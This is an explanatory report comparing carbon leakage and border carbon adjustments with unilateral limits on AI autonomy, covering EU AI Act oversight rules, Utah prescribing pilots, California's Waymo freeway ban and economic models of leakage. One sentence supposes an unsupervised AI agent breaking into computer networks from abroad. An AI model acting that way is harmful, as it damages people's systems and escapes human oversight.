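# Carbon leakage and border adjustment as precedent for unilateral limits on AI autonomy

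## What limits on AI autonomy and carbon border charges are

When one country restricts an activity and its trading partners do not, some of the activity may move to places that still allow it. Economists have studied this problem most closely in climate policy, where they call it carbon leakage. The European Union now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, partly to prevent it. Limits on AI autonomy could run into the same problem. Suppose a country requires lenders to have an employee approve every credit decision an AI system makes. The check takes ten minutes and costs €6 in wages, while the AI's work costs €1. A lender across the border uses the same software without the check, so it spends only €1 per application. If the two compete for the same borrowers, the first lender must absorb the extra €6, pass it on to customers who can go elsewhere, or move the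 work to a subsidiary in a country that doesn't require the check.

### Limits on autonomous AI

The foreign lender runs autonomous AI, meaning a system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions without a person approving each one. The home lender's identical software stops being autonomous once an employee has to sign off on every decision. Autonomy therefore depends on how a firm operates a system, and it cannot be determined from the finished loan contract. An autonomy limit is a legal rule that requires human approval, caps unsupervised action or forbids some autonomous uses. It is unilateral when one country or bloc adopts it while its trading partners have no equivalent.

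The best-known real example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, is looser than the lender's rule. It covers "high-risk" systems, including AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar. The article requires confirmation before anyone acts on a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must then verify the match separately, with exceptions for policing and border control. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 and still let its system decide most applications alone, as long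 as a competent person could step in.

The article also requires system builders to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points to an uneven division of responsibility for this problem between the firms that build AI systems and those that use them. The division matters for leakage because the firm that bears the cost of oversight is the one with a reason to move.

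None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, according to the National Law Review. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For now, the only way to observe whether Article 14 pushes work abroad is through what firms do in anticipation.

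Utah, by contrast, already has a strict limit on AI autonomy, because state law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, and it has begun to relax that limit one product at a time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe agreements under which the state temporarily changes how an existing rule applies to one AI product, under supervision. The office cannot grant one without the agency that regulates the industry. Doctronic, a health technology company, signed a 12-month agreement with the office that lets its AI renew prescriptions (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the system prescribes on its own, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

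A second Utah pilot goes further by covering new prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes the terms for Nolla Health, whose AI treats acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Staged review changes the cost as well as the safety of the arrangement. If the lender in the opening example had to check only one decision in ten, its average cost of approval would fall from €6 to 60 cents, and most of the foreign rival's advantage would disappear. Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal, which would leave little to pay a physician to review each one.

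California's rule is a plain prohibition. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles amended the permit of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, to bar its driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the events that led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo may still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. To regain the rest of its permit, it must show that its system reliably detects construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

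After California banned Waymo from freeways, the company also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that it wanted to "evaluate our performance". The usual fear about unilateral rules is leakage, which here would have meant more driverless freeway travel in other states, but for the moment there was less. This is a single episode, and Waymo may have been reacting to the incidents and the publicity more than to the order. Still, a firm that runs the same software everywhere sometimes has its own reasons to extend a local limit.

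### Where a rule attaches

The lender could escape its rule by moving some office work, but Waymo cannot serve a passenger in Los Angeles from Nevada. What a firm would have to move depends on whether the rule applies where a developer builds a system, where the system runs, or where people use its output. These places may be in three different countries. For example, a company could train a model in California, run it on servers in Ireland and sell its assessments of job applicants to an employer in Brazil.

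A rule on development binds the laboratories within a country's borders. A laboratory can avoid it by moving its research abroad, and customers at home may still be able to buy the foreign product. A rule on where systems run binds the operators of servers and machines. Its force depends heavily on the technology. A firm can move software to a foreign data centre far more easily than it could move a steelworks, but a self-driving taxi has to be where its passengers are. A rule on use binds anyone who serves people in the country, including foreign suppliers. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI Act applies in this way to foreign companies that place AI on the EU market.

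Rules on AI use can address foreign competition because they hold a home firm and its foreign rival to the same requirement when serving the same customer. But they don't cover AI work that goes into making another product. A foreign manufacturer might let AI agents run its purchasing and product design without supervision, then export an ordinary-looking machine whose buyer never uses the AI.

Most governments have little choice about which firms and activities their AI rules cover. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer at the frontier of general-purpose AI. These governments must deal with models from companies they can neither license nor tax. The duties they impose fall mostly on firms that deploy or buy AI, and their prohibitions address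 what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Schwab and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether strict rules in one market change products in others. One view is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documentation, so it gains little by applying the strictest standard worldwide. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost so much that the European one becomes the global baseline. Human approval is probably closer to the first case, because a firm can switch an approval step on for customers in one country and off for those in another.

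### Emissions trading, free allocation and border adjustment

In climate policy, a version of the lender's problem arises from carbon pricing. Under emissions trading, a government caps total emissions, issues permits up to that cap and requires each firm to hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. A factory that can cut emissions cheaply does so and sells its spare permits to one that cannot, and this trading sets a market price per tonne. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) works this way. If a permit costs €80 and a steelmaker emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, the rule adds €160 to the cost of that steel, while a competitor in a country without a carbon price pays nothing for its emissions.

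Under free allocation, the older protection against that gap, the government gives exposed firms some of their permits without charge. If the steelmaker receives one and a half free permits per tonne of steel, it has to buy only half a permit, and its extra cost drops from €160 to €40. It still has a reason to cut emissions, because it can sell any permit it no longer needs. But less of the carbon cost reaches the price of steel, so builders have less reason to economise on it. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *Carbon Border Adjustments* also reports a view that free permits are unsustainable and ineffective for decarbonisation. The closest equivalent for the lender would be a public subsidy towards its reviewers' wages. Exempting the lender from the rule would not be equivalent, because it would remove the human check that the rule exists to secure.

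A border adjustment leaves the home producer's cost in place and puts a matching cost on imports, sometimes with a rebate for exporters. Burton, Windorf and Ye (2026), in *Border Carbon Adjustments*, describe the typical calculation, which multiplies three quantities:

charge = carbon price × emissions per unit of the good × quantity imported

At a carbon price of €80 a tonne, foreign steel whose production emits 2.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel would face a charge of €200 a tonne, less any carbon price the producer had already paid at home. Most of the difficulty lies in determining embedded emissions, the emissions released in making a good, because officials can't measure them by inspecting a steel beam. They need data from the foreign plant or a default figure such as a national average, which can overstate a clean plant's emissions. The EU's charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism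 (CBAM), takes its price from the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) and is replacing the free allocation of emission allowances.

Some governments restrict emissions by regulation and have no carbon price to apply at the border. In theory, they could estimate an implicit price from what compliance costs their own producers. Burton and colleagues consider this the most difficult and least transparent way to build a border adjustment, and more likely to end in a trade dispute. An autonomy limit would face the same problem because no market sets a price for human approval. An official would have to decide that the lender's check is worth €6 and defend that figure to foreign governments whose own lenders might do the same check for €2.

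### Harm that moves and business that moves

Supporters of border adjustments have two separate worries, leakage and competitiveness loss. Leakage is the increase in the restricted activity that a unilateral rule causes elsewhere. Economists express it as a ratio to the reduction at home. Competitiveness loss is the sales, profit or investment that regulated firms lose to unregulated rivals, whether or not harm rises abroad. Both happen when a steel order moves from a regulated mill to a dirtier foreign one, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse.

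Leakage can occur even when home firms lose no business to foreign rivals. If a large country cuts its oil use, the world price falls slightly and drivers elsewhere burn more. Similarly, a lender barred from letting software make credit decisions alone might move those decisions to a subsidiary abroad, where the software can. Unsupervised decisions then increase outside the country, while the lender keeps its borrowers and profits.

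The reverse is just as possible, with business going abroad but no increase in the activity that the law restricts. An aluminium smelter that pays for carbon may lose orders to a foreign smelter that runs on hydropower and adds very little to world emissions. Similarly, the home lender may lose borrowers to a bank in a lower-wage country whose managers choose to have staff approve every decision anyway.

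A charge on imports can protect a home firm's sales in its own market, whether the limit is on carbon or on AI autonomy. It can prevent leakage only where the harm is tied to traded goods, so it cannot prevent leakage caused by cheaper oil abroad. The size of the problem is also uncertain, even for carbon. Burton and colleagues call the evidence mixed: most studies found little leakage, but much of that research dates from years of low carbon prices and generous exemptions, and more recent work has found significant rates, particularly in small, open economies.

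Which of these findings apply to AI depends partly on whether the harm stays where the activity takes place. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a factory releases it, so a tonne that moves abroad cancels a tonne saved at home. If California's order had sent driverless freeway trips to Arizona, the risk would have moved with them and Californian drivers would still have been safer. But an unsupervised AI agent that broke into computer networks could do its damage from any country. The comparison also depends on how cheaply firms can move the restricted work, and on whether anyone at a border could verify that a person had approved what an AI system did.

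## The theory of leakage and border adjustment

The leakage ratio compares a world with a unilateral rule to the same world without it:

leakage ratio = increase in emissions elsewhere ÷ reduction in emissions at home

Suppose a coalition of countries introduces a carbon price and cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes, while other countries emit 14 tonnes more than they would have otherwise. The leakage ratio is 14%, and world emissions fall by 86 tonnes.

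Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Climate policy and the 'carbon haven' effect*, warn against reading the ratio as the share of the coalition's emissions that has moved abroad. If the coalition originally emitted 1,000 tonnes, the extra 14 tonnes are only 1.4% of that. A rise in foreign steel output that would have happened anyway doesn't count as leakage.

A ratio above 100% means that the policy raised world emissions. This can happen when foreign plants are dirtier than the ones they replace. If a domestic mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and a foreign mill emits 2.5, then each tonne of production that moves abroad has a ratio of 125%. Ratios for whole economies are much lower, since a carbon price also cuts emissions in activities that face little foreign competition, such as heating homes. Branger and Quirion put typical estimates at 5% to 20% and found only one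 model with a ratio above 100%.

### Five channels

The most familiar channel is lost sales. If a carbon price adds €160 to the cost of a tonne of steel, a mill can either raise its price and lose customers to foreign mills, or hold its price and accept a lower margin, in which case the least efficient plants eventually close. Foreign mills fill the lost orders by producing more in their existing furnaces, which raises their emissions.

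Leakage through relocated investment takes longer to appear. A company that has already paid for a furnace may keep it running for years under a carbon price that would have stopped it from building the furnace. When the furnace wears out, the company builds the next one abroad. A country could therefore see little leakage in the early years of a policy and more when its plants need replacing.

Leakage through cheaper fuel depends on how much producers cut output when the price falls. Suppose a coalition burns 10 million fewer barrels of oil a year. If owners of expensive wells cut output by 8 million barrels as the price falls and foreign drivers burn an extra 2 million, the leakage ratio is 20%. If producers pump almost the same amount at any price, the price has to fall much further, and foreign drivers burn most of what the coalition gave up. In *Addressing leakage in the EU ETS*, Monjon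 and Quirion name the response of fuel supply to price, and how readily buyers switch between home goods and imports, as the two main reasons why estimates of leakage differ so widely.

Political debate concentrates on lost business, but Branger and Quirion report that fuel prices cause more leakage in virtually every model that includes both. However, capturing a power station's carbon dioxide and storing it underground does not lower fuel prices, because the station still burns fuel. Leakage also depends on how OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, responds. If it cut output by more than the coalition had cut demand, the oil price would rise and other countries would burn less.

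Clean technology can produce negative leakage, meaning that a policy at home causes emissions abroad to fall. Denmark, Germany and Spain guaranteed high prices for renewable power, which led manufacturers to improve wind turbines and solar panels. Branger and Quirion partly credit those policies for the growth of China's wind capacity from 2.6 gigawatts in 2006 to 75 gigawatts in 2012. But when one country cuts its emissions, each further tonne does less damage, so other countries have less reason to cut theirs. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) describes a model by Golombek and Hoel in which shared research can outweigh this temptation to free-ride by making cuts cheaper for everyone. Which effect is larger depends on the details of the model.

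Income effects are the hardest to predict, because they could raise or lower emissions. A country that gains a steel industry becomes richer, and richer populations tend to demand cleaner surroundings. In *Trade, Growth and the Environment*, Copeland and Taylor (2003) find the evidence for this effect quite convincing and see strong signs that it works through stricter regulation. But they say economists know very little about when it is strong enough to offset the growth of polluting industry. It is unlikely to do so for carbon, since the studies they review found that carbon emissions tend to rise with income, unlike some pollutants that people can see or taste. Cheaper oil also moves income from countries that export it to countries that import it, with no obvious net effect on emissions.

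A charge on imports mainly reduces the leakage caused by lost sales and relocated investment, and only for goods sold in the home market. The foreign mill loses its €160 advantage over home mills, and a company no longer gains by moving a plant abroad to supply its home customers. The charge may also encourage cleaner production abroad, depending on how officials calculate it. In a simulation by Alexeeva-Talebi and colleagues, described by Monjon and Quirion, requiring importers to cover the foreign producer's own emissions reduced emissions abroad more, while basing their payments on average EU emissions protected EU output better.

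The charge does little to reduce leakage through fuel prices, because the fuel that foreigners burn for their own use never crosses the coalition's border. It can even lower fuel prices slightly, because it gives factories that export to the coalition a reason to burn less fuel too. Weisbach and Kortum (2023) point out that even with a border adjustment, a carbon tax on production lowers the price of energy and so raises energy use abroad. The European Parliament's *Economic assessment of Carbon Leakage and Carbon Border Adjustment* (2020) likewise concludes that a complete border adjustment can eliminate leakage through trade in goods but does little about leakage through energy markets.

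### When lax rules attract industry

The fear that factories will move to countries with weak rules is older than carbon pricing. In the early 1990s, critics of the North American Free Trade Agreement predicted that polluting industry would leave the United States and Canada for Mexico. Economists call such a destination a pollution haven. Copeland and Taylor distinguish two claims about pollution havens that people often confuse.

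The pollution haven effect is the claim that stricter rules, with everything else unchanged, reduce a country's exports of dirty goods or discourage new plants. The pollution haven hypothesis is a stronger claim, that freer trade will move dirty industry from strict countries to lax ones. The hypothesis can hold only if the effect is strong enough to outweigh the many other reasons firms have for choosing a location, so the effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false.

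Taylor explains the reasoning behind the hypothesis using a model he and Copeland published in 1994. Two regions, North and South, differ only in their workers' skills. North is richer, so its people want a cleaner environment and its government taxes pollution more heavily. Dirty goods therefore cost more to make in North. When trade opens, South specialises in dirty goods and North in clean ones. Pollution falls in North and rises in South, and the world total rises because the dirtiest industries now operate under the weaker standards.

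Both regions nevertheless gain from trade in this model, because pollution stays where factories release it and each government has weighed the damage to its own people against the income. This argument doesn't apply to carbon, because a country that attracts a steel mill bears only a small part of the harm from the mill's emissions.

The model also produces havens so reliably because it leaves out every other reason to trade. Copeland and Taylor show what happens when they add capital. Dirty industries often need a lot of expensive equipment, and rich countries have more capital. If that advantage outweighs the cost of regulation, freer trade moves dirty production towards the strict country, and this shift tends to lower world pollution. A firm's decision comes down to an inequality. It moves if

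saving on regulation > extra cost of capital, labour and materials + freight + cost of moving

Suppose that, at a carbon price of €80, a mill would save €160 per tonne of steel by moving abroad. For each tonne, it would pay €70 more for capital and skilled workers, €50 for shipping back to its customers and €60 towards the cost of the move. These costs total €180, so it stays. If the carbon price rises to €100, the saving becomes €200 and the mill leaves. Regulation made staying less attractive at both prices, but it changed the mill's location only once the saving exceeded the cost of leaving.

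Differences in regulation are thus most likely to decide where firms locate when compliance is a large share of costs, the countries are otherwise alike and the industry is not tied to a mine, a port or a pool of specialists. Freight costs matter too, but they almost disappear for work that firms deliver as software. A chapter in Don Fullerton's *The Economics of Pollution Havens*, also titled *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (2006), adds that capital must be mobile and that trade rules must let firms relocate and still sell to the same customers. A border charge addresses the last condition. The mill can still move and sell to its old customers, but it no longer saves the €160 on what it sells them.

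### Why a country would tax imports

Protecting home producers is one motive for a border charge. Another argument for taxing imports would hold even if a country had no steel industry to protect. Foreign factories harm the country through their emissions, and the country cannot tax those factories directly, but it can control how much it buys from them.

If the country buys one tonne less of foreign steel, the world price dips. Foreign mills respond by producing a little less, and foreign customers respond by buying a little more. Only the drop in production reduces emissions. Call the share of the cancelled purchase that foreign mills stop producing *s*, the emissions per tonne of steel *e* and the harm from each tonne of emissions *d*. The harm that the country avoids by forgoing one tonne of steel is then *s* × *e* × *d*. Its own buyers ignore this benefit when they decide what to order,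 and a tariff of the same size makes them take it into account:

tariff = *s* × *e* × *d*

If making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, each tonne emitted does €80 of harm, and *s* is 0.75, the tariff is €120 per tonne of steel. Charging for the full €160 of harm would be too much, because a quarter of the steel that the country stops importing goes to other customers. If foreign mills produced the same amount at any price, *s* would be zero and a tariff would not reduce their emissions.

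Markusen (1975), in *International externalities and optimal tax structures*, derived the best taxes for one of two trading countries when production harms both. In the climate version of his model, the country taxes its own fossil fuel extraction according to the harm and adds a border adjustment, usually at a lower rate. Kortum and Weisbach (2025), in *Optimal Unilateral Carbon Policy*, call that lower rate a key but often overlooked feature of the model. The lower rate conflicts with the popular idea that a border charge should match the domestic carbon price.

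A large importer also has a selfish reason to impose a tariff, because buying less lowers the price of what it still imports. That gain comes at the expense of foreign sellers, and a government could present the tariff as climate policy. Kortum and Weisbach rule out this motive by requiring that the policy leave foreigners no worse off than they would be without it, with compensation if necessary. They therefore count harm to the whole world, not just to the countries that impose the tax.

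*Should a Carbon Tax be Differentiated Across Sectors?* (Hoel 1994) argues that a government able to set tariffs on all traded goods should tax carbon at the same rate in every sector, because the tariffs deal with foreign emissions. If legal or political constraints rule out such tariffs, the government should tax sectors that emit a lot and compete internationally at a lower rate than the rest of the economy.

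In Kortum and Weisbach's model, the tax on production should equal the rate that would apply without leakage multiplied by (1 − leakage ratio). When a small tax increase cuts emissions at home, the leakage ratio is the share of that cut that reappears abroad. If the rate without leakage is €80 and the leakage ratio for steel is 40%, the steel tax should be €48. At 100% leakage, it should be zero.

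A lower tax rate for exposed sectors is easier to justify in theory than to apply well. Hoel notes that special tax rates are likely to face the same lack of information and political pressures that prevent tariffs. Every industry has a reason to exaggerate its risk of leakage. Branger and Quirion describe energy-intensive industries as a strong, well-organised lobby, and say that all climate policies have given them more favourable rules than other sectors.

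### Taxing supply as well as demand

Taxes on the use of fuel lower its world price, which causes leakage that border charges can't prevent. A tax on extraction raises the price by leading the coalition to pump less oil, so people elsewhere burn less. But the higher price also leads foreign producers to pump more. Kortum and Weisbach show that the best policy combines the two taxes so that their effects on the price partly cancel.

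Their model divides the world into a coalition with a climate policy and a group of other countries without one. The coalition taxes its own fossil fuel extraction at a rate equal to the global harm per tonne of carbon dioxide. It then applies a lower border rate to imports of fuel and to the carbon in imported goods, and refunds the same amount on exports of fuel. The border rate is the part of the tax that falls on people who use fuel, and extractors bear the remainder:

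effective tax on extraction = global harm − border rate

Suppose the harm is $190 a tonne and the border rate is $95. A coalition oil company pays $190 when it extracts the fuel. If it sells the fuel at home, it can charge $95 above the world price, because imported fuel carries the border charge. If it exports the fuel, it gets $95 back. Either way it is $95 worse off, while every user inside the coalition pays $95 more.

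The right split depends on how foreigners respond to prices, much as the right tariff on steel did. If foreign producers would extract the same amount at any price, the whole tax should fall on extraction, because the higher price would reduce foreign use without increasing foreign supply. If foreign producers respond strongly to price, more of the tax should fall on use. Using 2018 data and treating the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as the coalition, Kortum and Weisbach found that a roughly even split was best.

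Under their policy, exporters of manufactured goods get no refund of the carbon tax, so they still have a reason to use less energy. For goods that the coalition can make almost as cheaply as its rivals, the government instead pays a subsidy on each unit exported. The subsidised goods replace foreign goods that would have taken more energy to make, and this more than offsets the leakage from lost exports. These subsidies can become expensive as the tax rises.

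The simpler combinations may be of more practical interest. In the simulations, a tax on consumption did considerably better than a tax on production alone. Combining taxes on extraction and production did substantially better still, and that combination needs a border adjustment only on fuel, so governments don't have to estimate the emissions embedded in imported goods such as steel beams.

This advice is least useful to the EU acting alone, because the EU extracts so little fuel. Adding the United States to the coalition roughly doubles its energy use but raises its extraction more than fivefold, which makes the policy much more effective. An extraction tax also works poorly if foreign producers can easily replace the missing supply. The model assumes that other countries neither retaliate nor join the coalition, the reactions that governments considering a border charge worry about or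 hope for most.

### What each instrument protects

No government has adopted anything close to Kortum and Weisbach's full policy. Governments usually choose among four instruments, which differ in which sales they protect and whether they leave buyers a reason to use less carbon.

| Instrument | Home producers' position in the home market | Home producers' position abroad | Buyers' reason to use less |
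|---|---|---|---|
| Import charge | Protected | Not protected | Kept |
| Import charge with export rebate | Protected | Protected | Kept at home |
| Free allocation tied to output | Protected, up to the value of the free permits | Protected, up to the value of the free permits | Weakened |
| Tax on consumption, replacing the tax on production | Protected | Protected | Kept at home |

An import charge lets the home steelmaker pass on its €160 carbon cost without losing customers to untaxed imports. It does not help the steelmaker's exports, which still carry the €160 when they compete in a third country with steel free of that cost. The EU's system has this gap, since exporters pay for their permits and get no refund at the border.

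An export rebate closes the gap. Weisbach, Kortum and Wang explain that a charge on imports and a rebate on exports together turn a tax on domestic production into a tax on domestic consumption. If the government refunds whatever carbon cost the mill paid, the mill gains nothing by making its exported steel more cleanly. A fixed refund avoids this, because a mill that cuts its emissions pays less for carbon but receives the same refund. Monjon and Quirion describe a simulation of the cement industry in which the rebate covered only the emissions of the cleanest technology available on a large scale. The effect of rebates on the climate is less clear. When Kortum and Weisbach added full rebates to a system like the EU's, with the OECD as the coalition, the results hardly changed.

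Free allocation protects output only if the number of permits depends on current production. Some schemes have based it on past production, so a company could close its plant and still receive permits. Branger and Quirion observe that such permits protect a firm's ability to earn but not its ability to sell. The owner becomes richer, but each additional tonne of steel costs as much to make as before, and production still moves abroad. When the mill instead gets its one and a half free permits for every tonne it makes, each additional tonne brings in permits worth €120, which helps the mill compete both at home and in export markets.

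The same €120 weakens the incentive to consume less. Suppose a builder could replace a tonne of steel with timber for €100 more than the steel used to cost. The builder switches if the carbon price adds €160 to the price of steel, but not if free permits hold the increase to €40. Switching would have avoided two tonnes of carbon dioxide at €50 each, less than the €80 price of a permit. Because the cap on total emissions hasn't changed, some other firm has to make those cuts at a higher cost.

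According to Monjon and Quirion, free allocation is better than a border adjustment at preserving home production but generally worse at preventing leakage. A border adjustment keeps imports from undercutting home producers, but it makes steel more expensive for everyone and shrinks the home market. Free permits keep the price down and home production up. This can reduce the net emissions cut without changing the leakage ratio much. Monjon and Quirion cite simulations by Fischer and Fox in which allocation tied to output slowed the growth of foreign emissions but hardly changed the ratio, because home industries also cut less. If a coalition's reduction falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and the increase elsewhere falls from 14 to 11, the ratio stays at about 14%, but the net cut shrinks from 86 tonnes to 69.

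A consumption tax covers the carbon in goods bought at home, wherever they were made, and exempts exports. On its own, it has the same economic effect as an import charge with a full export rebate, including the weak incentive to clean up production for export. The European Parliament assessment describes combining it with free allocation as a promising strategy for industries prone to leakage. In the steel example, free permits would hold the mill's carbon cost at €40, and a levy of €120 on every tonne of steel sold at home would bring the builder's carbon cost to the full €160. With a flat rate per tonne, officials would not need data from foreign plants, but those plants would gain nothing by becoming cleaner.

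## What simulation models predict for leakage, border charges and climate clubs

A carbon price can push emissions abroad, and the amount depends on how strongly firms and households respond to prices. Economists have mostly estimated that amount through ex ante studies, which simulate a policy in a model without waiting for a government to adopt it. They have used similar models to test border charges and climate clubs (groups of countries that share a climate rule and put tariffs on nonmembers).

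### How a model produces a leakage estimate

The usual tool is a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, a set of equations covering all the industries and regions of the world economy at once. The modeller starts with data on what each region produced, bought and traded in one year, usually from the Global Trade Analysis Project database. The modeller then chooses the numbers that determine responses to prices, such as how much a steelmaker cuts its energy use when energy prices rise, and sets the remaining numbers so that the model reproduces that year's economy.

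To simulate a policy, the modeller adds a carbon price in one region. Steel made there becomes more expensive, some buyers switch to imports, and foreign mills burn more coal to supply them. Fuel prices and wages also change, which affects every other industry. The computer finds new prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The modeller then calculates the leakage ratio by comparing emissions in the economy with and without the carbon price. The two versions differ only in the carbon price and its consequences, whereas in real data a recession or a jump in energy prices can hide the effect of a policy.

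Some economists prefer partial equilibrium models, which describe one or a few industries in more detail and take the rest of the economy as given. These models usually leave out the leakage caused by cheaper fuel.

CGE results depend heavily on the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers swap home goods for foreign ones. Modellers treat German and Turkish steel as similar but not identical products, so that a small price difference moves some customers and not all of them. In the standard version:

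home purchases ÷ imports = *k* × (home price ÷ import price)^(−*σ*)

Here *k* reflects buyers' tastes and *σ* is the elasticity. Suppose a country buys 80 tonnes of steel at home and 20 abroad, and a carbon price makes home steel 10% more expensive relative to imports. If the country still buys 100 tonnes in total, imports rise to about 23 tonnes when *σ* is 2 and to about 35 when *σ* is 8. The same carbon price therefore moves about five times as much production abroad at the higher value of *σ*, which the modeller chooses or estimates beforehand.

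### Two meta-analyses

The meta-analysis *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates of the leakage ratio in 25 studies from 2004 to 2012 that simulated a border adjustment. The mean ratio was 14% without the adjustment and 6% with it. Estimates ranged from 2% to 41% without it and from −41% to 27% with it. A negative ratio means that emissions abroad fell.

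Whenever a study ran the same scenario with and without a border charge, the charge lowered the leakage ratio. In Branger and Quirion's regression, which estimates the influence of each assumption separately, the charge lowered the ratio by about 6 percentage points. Covering every sector instead of only energy-intensive ones lowered it by a further 10.7 points, and export rebates lowered it by 4.1. Without a border charge, leakage was more than 5 points higher with high Armington elasticities than with low ones. "High" and "low" are relative to each study's own settings, because most of the papers didn't publish their elasticities. Even with outliers removed, about half of the variation remained unexplained, mainly because the models themselves differ.

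The charge also reduced heavy industry's output losses. Most CGE models predicted that energy-intensive industries would lose up to 3% of their output without a border charge, while partial equilibrium models predicted losses of 8% to 15%. The charge shifted part of the policy's cost to countries outside the coalition. Global welfare fell in the three studies that reported it, although none of them counted the benefit of a cooler climate.

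Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a much higher mean leakage rate of 27.27% across the 25 simulation studies in their statistical analysis, with rates ranging from −8.25% to 90%. Leakage was about 9 percentage points lower where the simulated policy included a border charge or a subsidy tied to output, which works much like free allocation. When the two measures were estimated separately, the border charge lowered leakage by nearly 8 points. The estimate for output subsidies was similar, but it came from so few cases that the true effect could be zero.

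The two averages differ mainly because they cover different kinds of studies. CGE models produced 87% of Branger and Quirion's estimates, and more than half of their studies came from a single special issue of the journal *Energy Economics*. In the newer sample, 36% of the studies used other models, many of which covered only energy or one carbon-intensive industry. Leakage is higher in such industries than across a whole economy. The newer sample also includes carbon markets that cover only part of a country. One study estimated leakage of 45% for California's market, because electricity suppliers there can buy power from neighbouring states.

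This difference in samples probably also explains why the two reviews disagree about CGE models. Branger and Quirion found that these models gave higher leakage than other models, which they attribute to the fuel-price channel. Chen and colleagues found that they gave leakage rates 17 percentage points lower, and suggest that economy-wide adjustments dampen the effect. The higher mean therefore doesn't show that leakage has doubled since the earlier review. For an economy-wide carbon price, 14% is the more relevant average, while a rule confined to a few exposed industries could cause considerably more leakage.

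Simulations give conflicting results on whether a stricter policy increases the leakage rate. Branger and Quirion cite one model in which leakage rose from 15.3% to 21% as Europe's cut deepened from 10% to 30%, and another in which it fell from 32% to 27%. Leakage is the ratio of the emissions increase abroad to the reduction at home, and a deeper cut raises both, so the ratio can rise or fall. In the newer review, higher carbon prices were associated with very slightly lower leakage. That result is hard to interpret, because in most CGE models the modeller sets the emissions target and the model calculates the price, which depends on many of the same conditions as leakage.

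Both reviews found that larger coalitions leak less, since fewer producers remain outside them. In the earlier review, expanding the coalition from Europe alone, with 15% of world emissions, to a group of industrialised countries and China, with 71%, lowered the leakage ratio by about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimated a drop of 4.7 points for every additional 10% of world emissions covered. Over the same range, the drop would be about 26 points, nearly all of their average leakage, so the relationship is unlikely to hold that far. Leakage also depends on which countries join. Chen and colleagues cite a simulation in which leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the EU's effort, and another that found fuel exporters crucial for limiting leakage through energy prices.

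### Steel and aluminium, with and without China

The effect of membership is easiest to see within one model. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 153 aluminium smelters and 892 steel mills around the world. In its model, a plant uses more of its capacity when the margin between the price it receives after carbon charges and its costs is larger. Unlike most CGE models, this one treats each metal as a uniform good, so buyers don't care where it comes from.

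They simulated a carbon price of $100 a tonne, first in the EU and UK and then with China as a third member. The first two columns of figures are their results, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the other two are calculated from those results.

| Coalition | Border charge | Cut inside | Increase outside | Leakage ratio | Net world cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK | No | 93.2 | 13.6 | 14.6% | 79.6 |
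| EU and UK | Yes | 91.3 | 7.9 | 8.6% | 83.4 |
| EU, UK and China | No | 865 | 58.5 | 6.8% | 807 |
| EU, UK and China | Yes | 852 | 42.6 | 5.0% | 809 |

For a coalition of the EU and UK, the border charge removes about two-fifths of the increase in emissions abroad but improves the net cut in world emissions by only 5%. The improvement is small because most of the cut would not have leaked anyway, and because the charge lets home plants produce and emit a little more. Adding China to the coalition increases the net cut tenfold, because China makes about half of the world's steel and more than half of its aluminium. The border charge then barely changes the net cut.

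The charge is less effective because foreign producers can choose where to sell. Clean smelters and mills send more metal to the EU, where the charge has raised prices, and dirty ones sell elsewhere. The charge also offsets little of the profit that EU and UK producers lose to carbon pricing, because they still pay for their own emissions and get no refund on exports. Their lost profits fall from $17.8 billion without the charge to $15.5 billion with it.

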